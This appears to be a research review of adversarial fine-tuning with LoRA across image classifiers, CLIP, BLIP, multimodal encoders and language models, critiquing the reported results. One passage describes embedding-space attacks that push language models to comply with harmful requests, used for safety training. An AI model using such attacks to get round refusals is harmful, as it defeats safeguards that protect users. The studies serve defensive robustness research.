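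Switching from PGD training to TRADES raised LoRA's clean accuracy by 6.8 points and lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.6. LoRA's low clean accuracy under PGD training was therefore not an inherent limit of the low-rank update. TRADES may have helped because it trains directly on clean images. If the learning rate was too low for LoRA, as its poor results elsewhere suggest, LoRA may have learned the task faster from clean images than from attacked ones.

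MART had the opposite effect. It raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning by 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9.1 points. For LoRA and SAFT, it lowered both. Under PGD-20, a weaker attack, MART raised the robust accuracy of LoRA and SAFT by 0.7 points each, so testing with PGD alone would have been misleading. MART doesn't always produce such low clean accuracy. Its RobustBench entry, a WideResNet trained with extra data, has 87.50% clean and 56.29% robust accuracy.

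The choice of loss is therefore a poor guide to a model's clean and robust accuracy. TRADES raised clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but on the ResNet-50 it gave lower clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (86.33% and 51.67%) than Liu and colleagues' ordinary adversarial fine-tuning (89.77% and 48.46%). To show that one method offers a better trade-off than another, researchers would have to vary β for each and compare clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy.

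### What happens without adversarial training?

Ordinary fine-tuning also involves a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, though only against much weaker attacks. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV 2025) tracks both measures during training for seven fine-tuning methods. Li and colleagues started from a ViT-B pre-trained with labels and tested it using 15-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size.

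On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think the network first learns to use its pre-trained features for the new task and only later learns non-robust features. Stopping early would keep more robustness but give up some clean accuracy.

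To explain why the number of trained weights might matter, they extend the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. If fine-tuning updates *k* of *d* weights, they calculate that each weak feature needs a strength of at least

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

for 99% clean accuracy. Full fine-tuning has *k* = *d*, so it could supposedly use weaker and more fragile features. But the calculation has an error. In their setup, fine-tuning every weight simply doubles all of them, which doesn't change the sign of the output or the classifier's accuracy. The formula nevertheless gives a lower requirement, because it counts each doubled feature as two independent ones. The theory therefore doesn't support their claim about full fine-tuning, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

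Li and colleagues compared the methods by taking the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that each reached at any point in training and computing the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. Compacter uses adapters built from small matrices, and IA3 learns to rescale the network's internal activations.

| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | IA3 | Adapters | Full fine-tuning | Linear layer |
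|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Caltech256 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Birds | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Dogs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while Compacter suits more complex ones. The evidence for BitFit is stronger, since its area on the simple tasks is 81.5% and 75% above the average of the seven methods. Compacter beats BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the three complex datasets, which could easily be noise. LoRA does better than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets.

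These areas include models from the middle of training, so they can't be used to rank the finished models. BitFit's robustness peaked higher than that of the methods that change the attention layers, but fell faster afterwards.

Li and colleagues found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to ordinary changes in image style. When they fine-tuned models on one style, such as clip art, and tested them on others, accuracy on the new styles rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off. Full fine-tuning had the highest average peak, at 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61%.

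The ranking may not apply to adversarial training either. In Hua and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary ViT-B, adversarially training only the bias terms gave much lower clean and robust accuracy than LoRA. Training the bias terms may be enough to adapt existing features to a simple task, but not to make those features resist a strong attack.

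## Do the findings carry over to vision-language and language models?

Low-rank adversarial training also works on models that match images with text, at least against weak attacks. With 16 labelled images per class, it raised CLIP's average accuracy under a small PGD attack from 10% to 67%, while clean accuracy was about one point lower than after ordinary LoRA training. Most of this evidence comes from perturbation budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, and it provides little information about whether LoRA protects what a model learned in pre-training. One 2026 study found slightly less forgetting in language models when training included perturbed word vectors, but these were only a small part of the training.

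### When the classes are sentences

In CLIP, the sentence vectors from the text encoder replace an ordinary output layer. An attacker therefore tries to move the image's vector towards a wrong sentence, and training uses TeCoA's loss to pull it back towards the correct one.

The sentence vectors are usable from the start, so CLIP doesn't need the separate first stage of Hua and colleagues' RoLI. But if training also updates the text encoder, the model can reduce its loss by moving the sentence vectors as well as the image vectors, which may also change the vectors of sentences that the new task never uses.

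In retrieval, the model ranks captions by their similarity to an image, or images by their similarity to a caption, rather than choosing from fixed classes. The attack changes only the image, so that it no longer matches its caption.

### Training CLIP on a few images per class

*DAC-LoRA* (2025) trains CLIP's LoRA corrections on attacks that start weak and grow stronger during training. It controls the schedule by measuring how close each attack is to the strongest one within the perturbation budget, and its loss is modelled on TRADES. The gradual increase in attack strength resembles the rising perturbation budget that kept full fine-tuning from collapsing in Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments.

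Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, use a fixed budget instead. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, adds rank-2 corrections to both of CLIP's encoders and solves

$$\min_{A,B} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[F(W_0 + BA, \delta; \xi)\right]$$

where ξ is a batch of training data, *F* is the loss on it and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. Each iteration moves δ in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, brings it back inside the budget, and then updates *A* and *B*. The next iteration continues from the same δ.

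The objective here takes the maximum outside the average, whereas Mądry and colleagues put it inside. As written, it selects one perturbation that most raises the average loss over all images, rather than the worst perturbation for each image. Suppose brightening one image raises its loss by 1 and darkening it lowers the loss by 1, while the opposite is true of a second image. Attacking each image separately raises the average loss by 1, but brightening or darkening both leaves it unchanged. Training on a shared perturbation is therefore an easier problem than standard adversarial training.

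Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the worst-case loss is close to zero. Halving the target size of this gradient takes about four times as many iterations and 16 times as many gradient computations. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly concave in δ, so that it has a single peak and simple gradient steps lead to the worst perturbation. A real network's loss may not meet these assumptions. Even if it does, the theorem doesn't guarantee a robust model, because the loss can be high at a stationary point.

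The experiments differ from the algorithm in the proof by updating δ up to ten times before each weight update and keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The table gives averages over eight datasets for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD-20 with a budget of 2 (presumably 2/255), both in per cent.

| Images per class | Ordinary LoRA | AdvCLIP-LoRA, one δ update | AdvCLIP-LoRA, six δ updates |
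|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 / 8.3 | 70.9 / 13.3 | 63.2 / 20.1 |
| 4 | 81.2 / 8.9 | 79.3 / 35.5 | 79.6 / 59.8 |
| 16 | 85.0 / 10.0 | 84.5 / 39.0 | 83.8 / 67.0 |

With one image per class and six updates, the model loses 15 points of clean accuracy and gains 12 points of robustness. With 16 images per class, it loses about one point and gains 57. More data also helped image classifiers, where LoRA came closest to full fine-tuning on datasets with many images per class.

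LoRA collapsed with a CLIP encoder in Hua and colleagues' Caltech256 experiment, but it did not here. On Caltech101, a similar but smaller dataset, AdvCLIP-LoRA reached 96.1% clean and 89.0% robust accuracy with just 16 images per class. The ready-made text classes may have helped, but Hua and colleagues also trained and tested at 8/255 with a separate attack on each image, so the two experiments don't show which difference mattered.

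Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested with FGSM, the one-step attack, at a budget of 10, but this test can be very unreliable. With one Caltech101 image per class and ten δ updates, the model had 76.5% accuracy under FGSM but 40.8% under PGD-20 at the smaller budget of 2. Every change allowed at 2 is also allowed at 10, so the true robust accuracy at 10 can't be above 40.8%. The PGD results are more credible, but without AutoAttack they could still be too high.

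An updated abstract of *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, for ICLR 2026, no longer mentions the convergence proof. It adds tests on classes and datasets not used in training, and reports better robustness than prompt tuning. These tests are closer to a measure of forgetting than new-task accuracy is, but comparing LoRA with prompt tuning can't show whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning.

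### AdvLoRA and retrieval

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that LoRA needs a better starting point for adversarial training. They work with BLIP, an image-text model with 223 million weights. Their method, AdvLoRA, trains 2.8 million weights, or 1.3% of that number.

To replace LoRA's usual random values and zeros, AdvLoRA divides the vectors that make up a pre-trained weight matrix into *k* clusters, where *k* is the LoRA rank. One LoRA matrix starts with the cluster centres, and the other with the distances from each vector to each centre. A further step adjusts the two matrices to bring their product close to the pre-trained matrix $W_0$. The layer then computes

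$$Y = XW_0 + \alpha XAB$$

where α is a trainable number that starts at 0.001, so the correction changes the layer very little at first. (Ji and colleagues write *A* and *B* in the opposite order to Hu and colleagues.)

The distances are an odd choice of starting values, because if a vector is 0.1 from its own centre and 2 from another, the product gives the other centre twenty times as much weight. So most of the match to $W_0$ has to come from the adjustment step. If that step ran until the squared error was as small as possible, the product would be the best rank-*k* approximation of $W_0$, whatever the clusters had been. That approximation consists of the strongest directions of $W_0$, which are also where PiSSA starts. Any lasting benefit of the clusters must therefore come from stopping the adjustment early or from how the values are divided between *A* and *B*.

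In an ablation on video retrieval, plain LoRA scored 54.2 under attack. Starting from clusters raised this to 55.8, the adjustment step to 57.5 and the trainable α to 58.0.

The main results are below. Recall@*k* is the percentage of searches that return a correct match among the first *k* results, and each figure averages recall at 1, 5 and 10 in both search directions. All models were trained and tested against PGD-3 with a budget of 1/255. MSCOCO and Flickr30K contain images, while MSR-VTT and DiDeMo contain videos, in which the attack changes one frame in five. UniAdapter adds small adapter layers to the model.

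| Method | Trained weights (millions) | MSCOCO | Flickr30K | MSR-VTT | DiDeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 223 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 39.9 | 50.3 |
| LoRA | 2.8 | 57.7 | 76.8 | 38.8 | 54.2 |
| Aurora | 0.3–0.6 | 65.6 | 77.2 | 57.6 | 56.6 |
| UniAdapter | 19.5 | 66.4 | 78.4 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| AdvLoRA | 2.8 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 |

AdvLoRA has the highest average on each of the four datasets, but it beats UniAdapter by less than half a point on Flickr30K and DiDeMo. Its largest leads over plain LoRA, 18 points on MSCOCO and 23 on MSR-VTT, probably reflect weak baselines too. On MSCOCO, LoRA scored 58.4 under attack after ordinary training and 57.7 after adversarial training, so adversarial training didn't make it more robust. Ji and colleagues list one learning rate for each dataset, and the rate for images is 0.00001, a twentieth of what Ghiasvand and colleagues used for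 LoRA in CLIP. LoRA's correction starts at zero, so it may have learned too slowly. Ji and colleagues conclude that plain LoRA was stuck in a local optimum, but their loss curves fit the slow-learning explanation, since AdvLoRA's loss is lower early in training.

The full fine-tuning results also look unreliable. On unaltered images, the fully fine-tuned model scored 71.7, lower than its score under attack on either image dataset. An attack should make retrieval harder, so either the attack was too weak or the two scores come from different setups. The same comparison contradicts a claim in the text that AdvLoRA beats every other method on unaltered images, since AdvLoRA scored 79.9, slightly behind plain LoRA (80.0) and linear probing (80.9).

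Stronger attacks revealed no large weakness in AdvLoRA. On MSCOCO, it scored 76.1 under PGD-3, 75.4 under PGD-20 and 81.6 under Square Attack with 500 queries. Ji and colleagues reported plain LoRA's score only under PGD-3, so these tests don't show whether AdvLoRA keeps its lead under the other attacks. AdvLoRA's score on Flickr30K varied little with rank, and FullLoRA's robustness likewise improved only slowly as rank increased.

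The time savings were small, as in the image classifiers. Training took 9% less time with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and 6% less with AdvLoRA, which also has to prepare its starting matrices. If we count matrix multiplications as before, three PGD steps take six units. The weight update adds three for full fine-tuning, two for LoRA and one for linear probing (training a linear layer on a frozen backbone). The predicted savings are therefore 11% for LoRA and 22% for linear probing, close to the measured 9% and 21%. Both LoRA and AdvLoRA used 15% less memory than full fine-tuning.

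### LoRA in the projection heads only

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, study encoders that map images, video, audio, thermal images and other inputs into one shared space. They freeze the encoders and put LoRA in a much smaller part of the model, the projection head that processes the encoders' output.

The head first learns to reproduce the encoder's clean features, so adding it changes little. It then trains on attacked inputs, updating either all its weights or only rank-8 LoRA corrections. Liao and colleagues compare several losses, including cross-entropy, which matches the attacked features to fixed class vectors, and an L2 loss, which pulls them back towards the clean features.

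The table shows results for UniBind, one of the encoders, on three kinds of input. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean inputs, then under attack at 8/255.

| Head | ImageNet | Thermal images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 / 0.3 | 72.9 / 0.2 | 70.6 / 1.5 |
| Cross-entropy, all weights | 63.8 / 4.7 | 74.5 / 98.6 | 40.1 / 48.3 |
| Cross-entropy, LoRA | 60.5 / 4.1 | 68.8 / 98.8 | 70.5 / 2.3 |
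| L2, all weights | 74.4 / 2.7 | 63.1 / 75.2 | 19.5 / 30.9 |
| L2, LoRA | 81.8 / 2.4 | 62.5 / 72.9 | 67.5 / 4.9 |

On ImageNet, robust accuracy stays below 5% with each of these heads. Hua and colleagues also found low robust accuracy with a linear layer on an ordinary backbone.

The thermal results can't measure robustness. When all the head's weights are trained with cross-entropy, accuracy is 74.5% on clean images but rises to 93.0%, 97.6% and 98.6% under attack as the attack budget grows from 2/255 to 8/255. An effective attack would lower accuracy as its budget grew. The test attacks probably targeted the frozen encoder instead of the encoder and head together.

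A head could succeed against such attacks simply by detecting attacked images and reversing the encoder's answer. The thermal dataset has only two classes, and the encoder misclassifies 99.8% of attacked images, so the reversed answer would be right 99.8% of the time. An attacker who knew about the head could target the reversed answer and defeat it.

On audio, LoRA preserved clean accuracy much better than training the whole head, but most of the apparent robustness disappeared. A small update that stays close to the original head would explain both effects. Liao and colleagues say that LoRA often reduces robustness, although they say in an appendix that LoRA heads match or exceed full ones. They also argue that freezing the encoder avoids forgetting. The encoder does keep its features, but its accuracy on clean audio fell from 70.6% to 19.5% with one of the heads attached. Prompts had a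 similar effect on CLIP.

### Why language models need a different perturbation

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a token by a small amount, as they can by raising a pixel's value by 1/255. Attacking the text itself requires running the model on many versions with different tokens, which is slow to repeat at every training step.

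The model's first layer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and these vectors can change continuously. For a text *x* with embeddings *E*(*x*), the attack becomes

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(E(x) + \Delta), y\big)$$

PGD can approximate the worst-case perturbation of the word embeddings, much as it does for images. Some methods perturb the hidden states in later layers instead. LoRA normally leaves the embedding table frozen, so a given ε stays the same size relative to the word vectors. If the embeddings were trainable, training could make that ε less harmful by lengthening all the word vectors.

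Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) used this approach for safety training in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The attack perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request to make the model more likely to comply, and LoRA training then makes it more likely to refuse. One version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Across five models with 2 to 7 billion weights, the training made models much less likely to comply with harmful requests under text-based attacks and largely preserved their general ability. So robustness to continuous perturbations can carry over to real text. Evaluators also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score if only compliance with harmful requests were measured.

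A successor, *MixAT* (2025), combines continuous perturbations with text attacks, because models trained only on continuous perturbations can remain vulnerable to some text attacks. These studies measure whether models comply with harmful requests, not the share of correct labels, so their results can't be compared directly with the robust accuracy of image classifiers.

### Can perturbations reduce forgetting?

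Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, use embedding attacks to help a language model remember earlier tasks. They train Llama 3.2 3B with rank-32 LoRA on six tasks in turn, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines, and keep the same LoRA matrices throughout. Their method, AdvCL, is unrelated to Fan and colleagues' method of the same name for pre-training on images.

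One part of AdvCL perturbs the embeddings of a quarter of each batch with a single PGD step to raise the loss, then adds the loss on these examples with a weight of 0.1. Another part perturbs embeddings towards the previous task's average features while training the model to still answer the current task correctly. This is meant to bring the two tasks' features closer together. A third part penalises features that are too similar to the current task's average.

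Liu and colleagues define forgetting as the drop from a model's best score on an earlier task to its score after the last task:

$$\frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \left( \max_{i \ge j} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j} \right)$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the score on task *j* after training on task *i*, and *T* is the number of tasks. The score is accuracy for classification and overlap with reference texts for summaries and headlines. The results under attack are averages over five kinds of attack, four on embeddings and one that swaps words or adds typing errors.

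| Training | Average score | Forgetting | Average score under attack | Forgetting under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 55.2 | 3.4 | 37.5 | 8.8 |
| With loss-raising perturbations | 55.9 | 2.7 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| With perturbations towards the previous task | 55.4 | 2.2 | 39.3 | 5.1 |
| All three parts | 56.6 | 1.5 | 44.2 | 2.8 |

Loss-raising perturbations reduced forgetting by just 0.7 points, or about seven answers in a thousand, and each task has only 200 test examples. The results are averages of three runs. Forgetting also decreased with a different task order and when Liu and colleagues added the perturbations to three other methods for learning tasks in sequence, though one of those improvements was only 0.1 points. The reduction under attack is larger and more convincing.

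The benefit on clean text also depends on the settings. Forgetting was 2.7 points with a budget of 0.10, rose to 6.0 at 0.15, and fell to 1.6 at 0.30. Liu and colleagues suggest that intermediate perturbations disturb learning without smoothing the model consistently, but they don't test this explanation directly. At a budget of 0.10, forgetting increased from 2.7 points with one PGD step to 3.6 with three and 3.9 with ten, and the last two are worse than ordinary LoRA. Stronger adversarial training also tended to make CLIP lose more of its old accuracy, so AdvCL may work because its attacks are mild.

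These perturbations are mild enough to leave the words recognisable. When Liu and colleagues replaced each perturbed vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary, they recovered the original text every time. Robustness to such perturbations is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who changes whole words, and an average over five attacks doesn't show how well the model did against word changes alone.

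### Measuring forgetting in each kind of model

AdvCL's tests measure how well a model retains the tasks it learned during fine-tuning, not whether it kept its general knowledge from pre-training. Liu and colleagues also didn't test full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether perturbations would remove the disadvantage that Shuttleworth and colleagues found for LoRA when a model learns several tasks in turn.

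AdvLoRA's retrieval scores come from the datasets it trained on, so they measure how well BLIP learned the new task. The same is true of the main accuracy figures for LoRA, FullLoRA and SAFT in image classifiers. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy tests pre-trained knowledge more directly, but the results for TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT come from updating the whole image encoder or from using prompts.

A useful experiment would fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet with the FARE loss, once updating all weights and once using LoRA, with a separate learning rate for each. Testing both versions on the 13 other datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used would show how much clean accuracy each loses at equal robust accuracy. Satellite images would be particularly informative because CLIP lost much of its accuracy on them after full fine-tuning with FARE.
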